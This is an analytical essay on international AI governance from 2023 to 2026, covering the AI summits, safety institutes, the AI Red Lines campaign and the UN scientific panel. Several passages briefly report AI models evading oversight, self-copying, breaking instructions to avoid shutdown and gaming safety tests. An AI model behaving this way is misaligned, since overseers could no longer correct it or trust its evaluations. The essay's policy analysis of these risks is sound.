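
At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, and ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks become severe. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris statement, issued nine months later, does not mention thresholds. In New Delhi in February 2026, 87 states endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

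### Four summit texts

The table compares the Bletchley Declaration with texts from three later summits: the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* from the AI Seoul Summit (2024), the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* from the AI Action Summit in Paris (2025), and the declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (2026).

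| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Only risks to "information integrity" | None named |
| Testing | Developers should test, and governments should build tools for testing | Governments promote "credible external evaluations" and write shared guidelines | No provision | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
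| Company duties | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety | A "particular responsibility", with safeguards such as human oversight | A note of the voluntary commitments made earlier | "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Development | Help for poorer countries to build capacity | Benefits "shared equitably", with training and joint research | The first priority, with a new platform for public-interest AI | The main subject: affordable access, skills and research |

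Governments were more specific in Seoul than at Bletchley, recognising that a model might escape oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. In Paris they commended the two earlier summits, so the safety norm stayed in the text mainly as a reference to past work. In New Delhi they used the word "voluntary" ten times in a short declaration.

Like catastrophic risk, human rights and market concentration lost their place at the summits. The unions and digital rights groups that had criticised Bletchley got much of their agenda into the Paris statement, in which governments promised to avoid market concentration, respect human rights and study AI's effect on jobs. France and India had prepared for the summit with a working group on governance that met for seven months. According to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the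 group included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. A year later, the New Delhi declaration covered energy use and retraining but neither human rights nor market concentration.

Comparing declarations is a rough way to measure a norm, because omitting a sentence from one does not repeal it in another. No original signatory has withdrawn from the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The lapsed work on thresholds is better evidence that the norm weakened, because ministers had set a date for it.

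### Refusing in Paris, signing in New Delhi

The published list of Paris signatories names 57 states (Estonia appears twice), including China and India. Unusually for these summits, it also includes outside organisations, such as the AI company Hugging Face and the European consumer federation BEUC. Six of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are missing: the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

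The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. But Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and he warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", BusinessCloud reported. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions speculation that the Americans disliked the language on diversity. It also cites a Times report that Washington had demanded a text that did not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final statement still covered AI's energy use and referred to the UN several times. It left out existential risk, but governments had avoided that phrase at Bletchley too, so the omission may have had nothing to do with American pressure.

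Britain refused to sign for nearly the opposite reason. A government spokesperson, quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, agreed with much of the text but wanted more "practical clarity" on global governance and better answers to "harder questions" about national security. Twycross (2025), a minister, gave the same explanation to a fellow member of the House of Lords five months later and added that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied any link to the American refusal, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, told the BBC it was difficult to tell which parts of the statement the government disagreed with.

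His doubt looks stronger in hindsight, because Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. The declaration offers no clarity on global governance, and on security the governments mostly agree that they need to understand it better. By its own test, Britain should have refused again. The most obvious difference was that the United States signed this time, although Britain also had a new trade agreement with India.

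Officials had settled the New Delhi text well before leaders arrived. EU officials were preparing for talks on it in mid-January. On 10 February, EU staff sent national delegations a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which matches the final version almost word for word, apart from corrections to spelling and grammar. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the declaration was expected on Friday 20 February but came out late on Saturday. Since the wording hardly changed, the hosts may have spent the extra day collecting endorsements. The number of endorsers rose from 86 countries and two organisations in Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) to 91 in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). They include China,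 Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

That Friday, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). On the same day, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) linked the EU's endorsement to "strengthening global AI governance". The United States and the EU could both endorse the declaration because it does not contain the word "governance".

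### The case for a change of subject

Most countries have no frontier developer. In Seoul, governments had agreed to promote outside evaluations of models "developed in our jurisdictions", but Rwanda had no such models. Governments like Rwanda's are more likely to worry about the price of computing power, poor internet connections and a shortage of trained people. If rich countries adopt AI in medicine, farming and schools while others cannot afford it, the gap between them will grow, and safety tests will not close it. The New Delhi declaration begins its list of subjects with connectivity and affordable access.

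Some governments also saw access as a question of power. Fortune reported that many people hoped the New Delhi summit would help middle-sized countries keep the benefits of AI from going to a handful of American and Chinese companies. In NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute said it would be good for the world if people stopped seeing AI as only a race between those two countries. Few governments can build a rival to the largest models. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, many panellists preferred to focus on particular national needs, and India's own priorities included public services that work across its 22 languages.

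Wider access can also serve safety. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Hindi, and a developer that tests only in English will not find out. In Seoul, ministers had already asked for tests that account for different languages and cultures. In New Delhi, AI companies made separate voluntary promises, the Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which included better evaluation in more languages.

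The American argument was about innovation. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled that Vance had tried in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Kratsios thought that countries would adopt AI more slowly under bureaucracies and central control. On this view, delay also harms people, such as patients who wait longer for a drug that AI could have helped to find, and governments that regulate before anyone can measure the danger will often regulate the wrong thing. Kratsios offered countries "sovereign" AI in place of global rules. He told Ratna (2026), in *Trump's science tech man lays out White House's global AI strategy*, that American companies would build the infrastructure and the country using it would own it.

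The United States also had AI to sell. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) announced its aims. According to DW, Vance had warned in Paris against cheap Chinese alternatives, which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". A country that buys its whole system from American suppliers would own the data centre but still depend on Washington for chips and updates.

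### The case against it

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the Paris summit, writes that it left little room for extreme risks, the original subject of the summits. Organisations that wanted to present work on security threats or company safety frameworks had to book hotels around the city at short notice. Speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction, and there was little discussion of current harms either. He did not object to development as a topic, but argued that the UN, the OECD, the G20 and others were already working on it, while Bletchley had created the only high-level meeting devoted to extreme risks.

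Countries without an AI developer also have an interest in safety. Someone could use an American model to plan a cyberattack on a hospital in Nairobi, and a pandemic would reach countries that had never used AI. A summit is the only way these countries can influence how a Californian company tests its product, so a summit on safety arguably matters more to them than to the United States, which can regulate the company directly.

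The Seoul statement is the best evidence that governments could address both severe risk and access. Its three main parts are called safety, innovation and inclusivity, and in it ministers asked for both outside evaluations and fairer access. Developing countries' claims explain why access moved to the top of the agenda, but not why severe risk disappeared from it. American opposition explains that disappearance better in New Delhi, where India wanted the United States to sign, than in Paris, where the United States did not sign anyway. France had its own reason to talk about opportunity, as President Macron was using the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

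### What the staff kept going

The International AI Safety Report continued through both summits, although governments did not mention it in either declaration. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and leads about a hundred independent experts for each full edition. They review research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on which safeguards work. Some thirty countries, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominated people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The writers decide what goes in, whereas governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summary for policymakers line by line. The writers can therefore publish findings that a government dislikes, but no government has to accept them. They also avoid recommending particular policies.

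The international report's secretariat is a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, so its staff work for the British government. This gave the report stable support while summit hosts changed every year, but it also made the report depend on Britain's interest in the subject. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, where, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, it was discussed in a back room. The experts published two shorter updates that autumn and a second full edition in February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

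The second project was the network of government safety institutes. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) recorded a promise by ten countries and the EU to cooperate on testing. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. Its staff ran joint exercises in which several institutes gave the same models the same tests, in different languages, and compared the results. This work matters because if two institutes test the same model and get different results, a company can dismiss both.

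In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. Its purpose had also narrowed. Members now concentrated on measuring what models do, which is useful both to governments that want strict safety rules and to those that mainly want to sell reliable products.

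The two projects allow a rough comparison of how political attention affects technical work. The report is public, has a famous chair who warns about catastrophe, and comes out just before each summit. The network produces methods papers that few ministers will read. The United States stopped backing the report but stayed in the network, as one would expect if a low profile helps. Ó hÉigeartaigh had recommended this approach after Paris, calling for separate technical channels for security risks and arguing that a narrow focus on the most advanced models would threaten the American programme less than broad regulation would.

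But a low profile cannot fully explain the network's survival. It did attract political attention, or its members would have had no reason to drop "safety" from its name, and it survived partly by adapting. It also had funding from national budgets, permanent staff and a use in national security, since governments want to know whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. The report lost American support but still came out because Britain and the other backers wanted it.

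Staff could preserve only some of the work ministers had begun in Seoul. They can measure how much a model helps a novice with a virus, but they have no authority to decide how much help is too much. Governments had taken on that decision when they promised thresholds, but after Paris mostly campaigners were asking them to make it.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting for the organisation's 80th anniversary. It is an appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI system may cross, with strong enforcement. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, organised it with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

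More than 200 people and 70 organisations signed the call at its launch, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The totals later passed 300 and 90. Signatories include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Groups from two camps that had been at odds in 2023 also signed. Connected by Data had helped coordinate the letter against the Bletchley summit, and the Center for AI Safety had published the statement on extinction.

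Some signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, worked for the companies that the limits would restrict. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company. It had also signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu, but was one of the signatories that had not published the promised framework.

The organisers define a red line as a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. They give ten examples of red lines without endorsing any particular one. Five of the examples extend something that governments, scientists or campaigners had already agreed.

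| Example of a prohibition | Precedent that the organisers cite |
|---|---|
| Letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons | An understanding between the American and Chinese presidents, 2024 |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | UNESCO's Recommendation, 2021 |
| Helping to develop weapons of mass destruction | The treaties on biological and chemical weapons |
| Systems that copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission | A statement by Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing, 2024 |
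| Systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control | The Universal Guidelines, 2018 |

The other five cover weapons that kill without meaningful human control, systems that pose as people, harm to children, mass manipulation by AI that persuades better than human experts, and the uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Richard Price's work on chemical weapons suggests that extending accepted rules in this way is a good strategy. But some of the precedents are weaker than the organisers imply. They write that UNESCO's members adopted the prohibition on mass surveillance, but those governments agreed to apply it only "on a voluntary basis". Governments at the OECD had not adopted the Universal Guidelines' termination duty.

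### Limits that are hard to define or check

Critics object that many of the proposed red lines are too vague to enforce. Almost every developer uses AI to write code for its next model. A ban on systems that "significantly" improve themselves without permission therefore depends on what counts as significant and whether a manager's general approval counts as permission. If a threshold is exact, a developer could keep a model just below it and claim to be safe.

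The organisers reply that scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions together. There is a precedent for agreeing on the principle first. Governments signed a framework treaty on the ozone layer in 1985 that set no limits on CFCs, and added the limits two years later in Montreal. But a general commitment is of little use if nobody later sets the numbers, as happened with the thresholds from Seoul.

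Checking compliance is probably the harder problem. International inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, which they could find and weigh. An AI model is a file that somebody can copy. Only tests can show whether it can help someone make a virus. Those tests require the developer's cooperation, and users sometimes find abilities that the testers missed. A shutdown test can show that a system stopped once, in one setting, but not that it always will.

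The campaign proposes an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and suggests that the network of institutes could contribute. The institutes have relevant skills, but they cannot enter a company's premises or demand its models. The organisers cite the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can agree, but it also shows the risk of an agreement without inspections. The treaty has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

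Some of the lines are easier to verify than others. An inspector could use a chatbot to check whether it tells users that it is a machine. Buyers and employees can sometimes enforce a limit as well. The organisers point out that in early 2026 the American company Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. But a limit in a private contract protects nobody once a competitor accepts the work.

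### From a public appeal to official meetings

Unlike the OECD's expert group, which drafted in private and produced text that governments could adopt, the Global Call's organisers campaigned in public and recruited famous supporters for a demand that anyone could understand. They could ask for more because no government had to agree to their wording. Leaving the red lines undefined also helped them keep a broad coalition together, but it meant they had no text ready for diplomats to copy into a draft.

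They had a plan for reaching the drafters. Willing governments would raise red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. States would endorse a first set in New Delhi, and UN bodies would then refine them. By the end of 2026, either the General Assembly or a group of ministers would open the way to treaty negotiations. Two days after the launch, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI.

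In the first six months the organisers held six workshops in five countries and spoke to diplomats from more than twenty. They report that the same six dangers came up "independently" at every workshop, including loss of control, offensive hacking and harm to children. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the campaign convened the meetings and the six dangers closely match its published examples. The organisers also list Vance among the leaders who support binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris.

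One of the workshops took place in Delhi during the summit. By then EU delegations had had a nearly final declaration for more than a week. It contained no red lines, and governments endorsed it without adding any. The campaign made more progress inside UNESCO, where a network of civil society groups and academics set up a subgroup to refine possible red lines. Campaigners also hoped for support from France, which held the 2026 G7 presidency and named AI safety as a priority that February. Later that year, the UN's human rights chief also called for red lines.

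## The UN technology office, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, 2023 to 2026

The AI summits had no permanent staff, so each new host could change their focus. Between 2023 and 2026, officials and member states of the United Nations, which has a large permanent staff, turned an advisory group's proposals into two lasting processes: a panel of 40 scientists that reports on AI every year, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and civil society. Neither can make rules, but the organisers of the second Dialogue, in May 2027, have a mandate to get governments to agree on priorities for governing AI internationally.

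### The envoy and the Advisory Body

In 2017, António Guterres raised AI in his first address to the General Assembly as Secretary-General. He recalled in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* that only two other leaders used the term that year. His technology envoy since 2022 has been Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat who earlier chaired the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

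In July 2023 Guterres told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI. He named three very different bodies as possible models: the nuclear energy agency, which sends inspectors; the civil aviation agency, which sets technical standards; and the climate panel, which reviews research. That October, a week before the Bletchley summit, he set up a High-level Advisory Body of 39 experts to work out the options. Gill's office served as its secretariat.

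The members came from camps that were arguing with each other elsewhere. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then the Spanish government's secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Other members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, Jaan Tallinn, one of the AI safety movement's main donors, and Abeba Birhane, a prominent critic of the industry's influence. Manyika helped to lead the group even though his company would have to follow any new rules, an arrangement that health officials would not accept with a tobacco executive.

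In December 2023 the group published the interim version of its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. It put off choosing an institution and listed seven functions that somebody should perform internationally, from regular scientific reviews, the easiest, to enforcing norms, the hardest. In the final version, published on 19 September 2024, the group made seven proposals. It considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage, so states never had to reject one. It said that states might need a body with powers to verify and enforce if the risks became more serious.

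### What the Compact kept

On 22 September 2024, three days after the final report came out, states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. Delegates had no time to use the final report, but the interim version had been available to them for nine months. Gill's office also supported the Swedish and Zambian diplomats who led the Compact talks. The diplomats' first draft, in April 2024, already included a scientific panel and a global dialogue.

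| Advisory Body's proposal, September 2024 | What states agreed |
|---|---|
| A scientific panel on AI | Accepted in the Compact and set up in August 2025 |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days, alongside other UN meetings |
| An exchange for technical standards | A call for standards bodies to work together |
| A network of training centres | Partnerships and the use of existing programmes |
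| A global fund for AI | A study of voluntary financing; still only a proposal in July 2026 |
| A global framework for AI data | A working group on data governance in general |
| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | A permanent office for all digital technology, built from the envoy's |

States accepted the two proposals that committed them to reading reports and holding discussions, and weakened the ones that needed money or new staff. The proposal in the last row, a permanent AI office at UN headquarters, came from a group that relied on the envoy's office. States instead made the envoy's office permanent as the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which opened in January 2025. This gave its officials security, but states kept control of the scale of their work by giving the office a general digital mandate and expecting it to build on existing resources.

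Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington calls the panel the direct product of the Advisory Body's recommendation. The wording, timing and access all support her account. But in 2018 France and Canada had already proposed an AI panel modelled on the climate panel. That plan became the Global Partnership on AI, whose membership was never as broad as the UN's. The Advisory Body and its secretariat are better described as the people who got an existing proposal into a text that all states would adopt.

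### Rewriting the terms

The Compact did not settle who would choose the scientists or what the Dialogue would produce. The President of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead talks on these questions, as Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel* reports. The ambassadors consulted states in January and February 2025 and outside groups on 18 February, according to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

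Under their first draft, dated 19 March, the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to work alongside a second body of 40 members, according to Hi-Network's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). By May the ambassadors had replaced the two bodies with a single panel of 40. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* explains that a separate committee would appoint the panel, with states nominating ten committee members and the Secretary-General appointing ten. Later drafts dropped the committee.

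| Version, 2025 | Who chooses the panel | Conflicts of interest | What the Dialogue leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes a closed list and the Assembly appoints | Candidates should disclose them | A chapter on AI in the review of the Compact |
| Third revision, June | The same, with at most two members per nationality | Candidates must disclose them | A separate Assembly resolution on AI governance |
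| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same, but with at most two per affiliation | Candidates must disclose them | A negotiated declaration that outsiders could also endorse |
| Adopted text, 26 August | The same, with at most two per nationality or affiliation | Candidates must disclose them | Consultations "to agree on common understandings" |

The planned result of the Dialogue became more ambitious and then less so. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) provided only for a chapter in another document. The third would have had states adopt a resolution on AI governance, and the fourth called for "intergovernmental negotiations" on a declaration. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) kept the common understandings but removed the negotiations,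 the declaration and the endorsement by outsiders.

On 17 July the two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), put the fourth revision under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a state objects by a deadline. They gave delegations until 1 p.m. the next day. At least one government probably objected, because the adopted version differs from that revision on several points, but the record does not show who asked for the last change. The Assembly then adopted the resolution without a vote.

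Outside groups could comment on the drafts. A coalition sent a joint letter on the first draft, ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025). CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, asked for arrangements that would keep the two processes flexible. In June, Global Partners Digital warned in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that the talks were moving away from human rights and transparency.

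In the third revision, the ambassadors later made disclosure of conflicts of interest compulsory, as campaigners had wanted, but they dropped the second revision's reference to "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The timing of the new requirement is consistent with civil society influence, though governments had their own reasons to want it.

### Appointing forty scientists

The Secretary-General's open call drew more than 2,600 candidates. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and Gill's office reviewed them, according to the Inquirer. Guterres then recommended a list of 40, which the Assembly approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had demanded a recorded vote, voted against, as did Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 states did not vote.

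The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The delegate also complained that the selection of members had not been transparent, and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel can only publish reports, so the complaint about authority is weaker than the one about transparency, since governments had to accept or reject the list of members as a whole.

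Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the expert nominated by Russia, who its delegate said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Under the resolution, candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated and keep the disclosure up to date. The resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures or specify which interests disqualify someone. Members also promise, as UN experts, not to take instructions from any government or other source.

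Ties to companies raise the same problem. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that governments widely agreed on protecting the panel from such companies. That agreement evidently did not extend to excluding their employees. The four are a small share of the 40 members, and people who work on large models know things that others do not. Still, the public cannot judge these conflicts without seeing the disclosures.

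The panel's members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Ressa had announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN five months before her appointment. Both had campaigned for binding limits on AI, though the panel is not allowed to recommend policy.

Oweke also describes a struggle over the secretariat. UN agencies compete for money and mandates. Governments did not want to give the work to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and asked the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system instead, "within existing resources". Guterres nevertheless made Gill the coordinator. The panel lists 21 people in its secretariat. Nine are from Gill's office, including everyone who handles coordination, fundraising and communications. Officials from other parts of the UN serve as rapporteurs, and three people from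 the United Nations University help with drafting and answer to the panel on content.

This is some of the best evidence that UN staff can work around the governments they answer to. It also fits badly with Qi Liu's theory that an organisation's staff expand into new subjects only when the leading state cares about those subjects, because Gill's office kept its role after the United States had turned against the project. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic foundation, made up for part of the missing American support with money or help in kind. But the sums and staff are modest, so American opposition may still have limited what the office could do.

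### The preliminary report

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, about three months after it began work. It met in person once, for three days in Madrid, and held more than 60 meetings online. The mandate covers only civilian uses, so the members left out autonomous weapons.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that AI is improving faster than methods for managing its risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It describes two main ways this could happen. People with little training might misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or people might lose control of AI agents, which plan and act towards goals with little supervision. The panel says that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that models in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some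 models can also recognise a test and give misleading results, so a good score may not mean that a model is safe.

The members do not estimate how likely a catastrophe is. They also make more cautious claims about biological weapons than about control of AI. They write that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make such weapons, but that the extent of the danger is poorly understood.

AI development is concentrated in a few countries and companies. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, and private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. At some steps in the supply chain, such as the design of AI chips, a single company has at least 80 per cent of the world market.

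The panel's most important point for safety norms is that developers largely design the tests of their own models and choose most of what government experts see. Assurance of safety therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess to common standards. The argument was already familiar to researchers, but diplomats can now cite it from a panel appointed by the General Assembly, without appearing to side with a campaign.

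The panel handles disagreement less well. Members describe the report as a "broad consensus", and none of them has to endorse every point. They do not record who dissented or on what. The disagreements they do describe are usually between outside researchers. On economic growth, for example, they cite estimates that AI will add less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years, estimates of a 5 to 7 per cent gain in output, and a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply.

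They also list seven subjects on which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, biological misuse and whether governance measures work. Loss of control is not among them, although scientists disagree sharply about its likelihood. A government that doubts the warning will want to know whether all 40 members share it, which the report does not make clear.

UN leaders were less restrained than the scientists. Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). Gill said in a statement published by the United Nations that the report had put the facts on record, "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". That goes too far, because the panel's job is to review existing research and it did not repeat any experiments.

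Some sentences in the report also favour the UN. The members assume that the UN is the "foremost global forum" for risks of this scale, and they call a UN platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, states and scientists. They may well be right, but these are political judgements rather than scientific findings, and they suit the officials who support the panel.

### Two days in Geneva

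The members presented their report at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired it. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations from outside government. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 4,200 participants, perhaps because it used a different definition.

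The co-chairs divided the discussion into four clusters and invited both states and outside groups to apply to lead them. The subjects included AI's effects on society, the gap between rich and poor countries, and safe, secure and trustworthy AI. This gave outsiders better access than campaigners have in the talks on autonomous weapons, where they can speak but not run sessions. Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, which companies partly fund, co-led the session on safety.

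Access was not equal, however. According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), governments had two hours of the first morning's plenary and everybody else had one. At least two of the clusters met at the same time that afternoon, so a charity or a small country with one representative had to choose between them, while a large company could send someone to each.

Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, contrasted the UN process with that summer's G7 summit, where heads of government met with technology executives. She wanted the Dialogue in Geneva to connect the panel with the government institutes that test AI models, so that they could agree on what to measure. Her main precedent was the UN's civil aviation agency, whose founding in 1944 replaced a patchwork of national rules. But governments gave that agency the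 task of setting standards, which they have not given the Dialogue. Her proposal to connect the panel with the testing institutes is more practical, because the institutes already have staff who can do the work.

In September the co-chairs published their own summary, which they had not negotiated with delegations. They saw four areas of emerging convergence. The first two, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, are that countries should weigh AI's benefits against its risks, and that gaps in computing power, skills and institutions still determine who benefits. CADE adds human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation to the recurring themes. Hardly any government would object to these statements, so they are weak evidence that a norm is spreading. The co-chairs also noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and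 institutional forms of AI governance".

Civil society groups prepared their own account before the summary came out. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* praised the co-chairs for bringing in different groups, listed gaps in the discussion, and asked for a second Dialogue with a firmer basis in human rights. The groups could influence the summary by persuading two ambassadors. This is much easier than persuading 193 governments, but less valuable, because no government has to accept what the ambassadors wrote.

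### Common understandings by 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair it. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because, besides running the meeting, they must hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. States will use the result in their review of the Global Digital Compact, planned for September 2027.

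The mandate covers priorities, and states could meet it with a list of subjects. The phrase "safe and trustworthy AI" would qualify as a common understanding. So would a statement that developers should let outsiders test their most capable models, which would be a real norm. Companies and campaigners can contribute views, but only governments will decide, because states removed the earlier plan for outsiders to endorse the text.

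The resolution does not define agreement. Chairs of UN consultations usually seek a text that no government objects to, and Washington's rejection of global AI governance would make that difficult. But states at the General Assembly can vote, unlike members of the weapons convention in Geneva, and in February 2026 they appointed the panel over American objections. They could adopt common understandings the same way, but the text would then lack the support of the country where most of the leading developers are based and would put little pressure on those companies.

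Joris de Mooij, in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), suggests that the new co-chairs use the panel's work to guide the consultations, which could help them get past general statements. If scientists report that regulators depend on the tests developers choose to share, governments can negotiate over access to tests, a more definite subject than trust. But the panel's next annual report is due at the second Dialogue itself, so delegates would need to see its findings earlier to use them in the consultations.

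Both processes also face a review. States may decide in September 2027 whether to continue their terms of reference, even though the panel members' appointments run until February 2029. The review gives the panel and its secretariat a reason to be useful to governments, and perhaps to avoid offending them.

### Political balance and scientific quality

Governments chose the panel partly to represent the world. The rules call for geographical and gender balance and allow at most two members of each nationality, so the selectors could not choose the 40 members solely for their accomplishments in AI research. A critic could reasonably suspect that this weakens the panel's scientific work.

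Oweke thinks a panel of this kind needs credibility with scientists, which depends on rigour and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings. It also needs legitimacy with governments, which are more likely to use findings from a body that represents them and answers their questions. Too much government involvement damages the science, but officials may ignore the science if governments are too little involved. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted a modest way for governments to guide the panel's administration, while rich countries opposed any channel for government influence.

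The UN's climate and biodiversity panels deal with this by giving governments and scientists separate roles at each stage. Governments help to set the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries, while experts assess the evidence. This works but is slow. According to Oweke, a cycle takes six or seven years for climate and three for biodiversity. The AI panel reports every year and has no comparable review by governments. The resolution left its working methods undefined because states could not agree on them. When the Assembly appointed the members, Britain's delegate urged them to agree on and publish rules for evidence and disagreements.

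The selectors had 65 candidates for every place, so they had room to look for both expertise and balance. A varied membership can also improve the evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". That mistake is a safety problem, and a panel drawn mainly from California and London would have been less likely to look for it.

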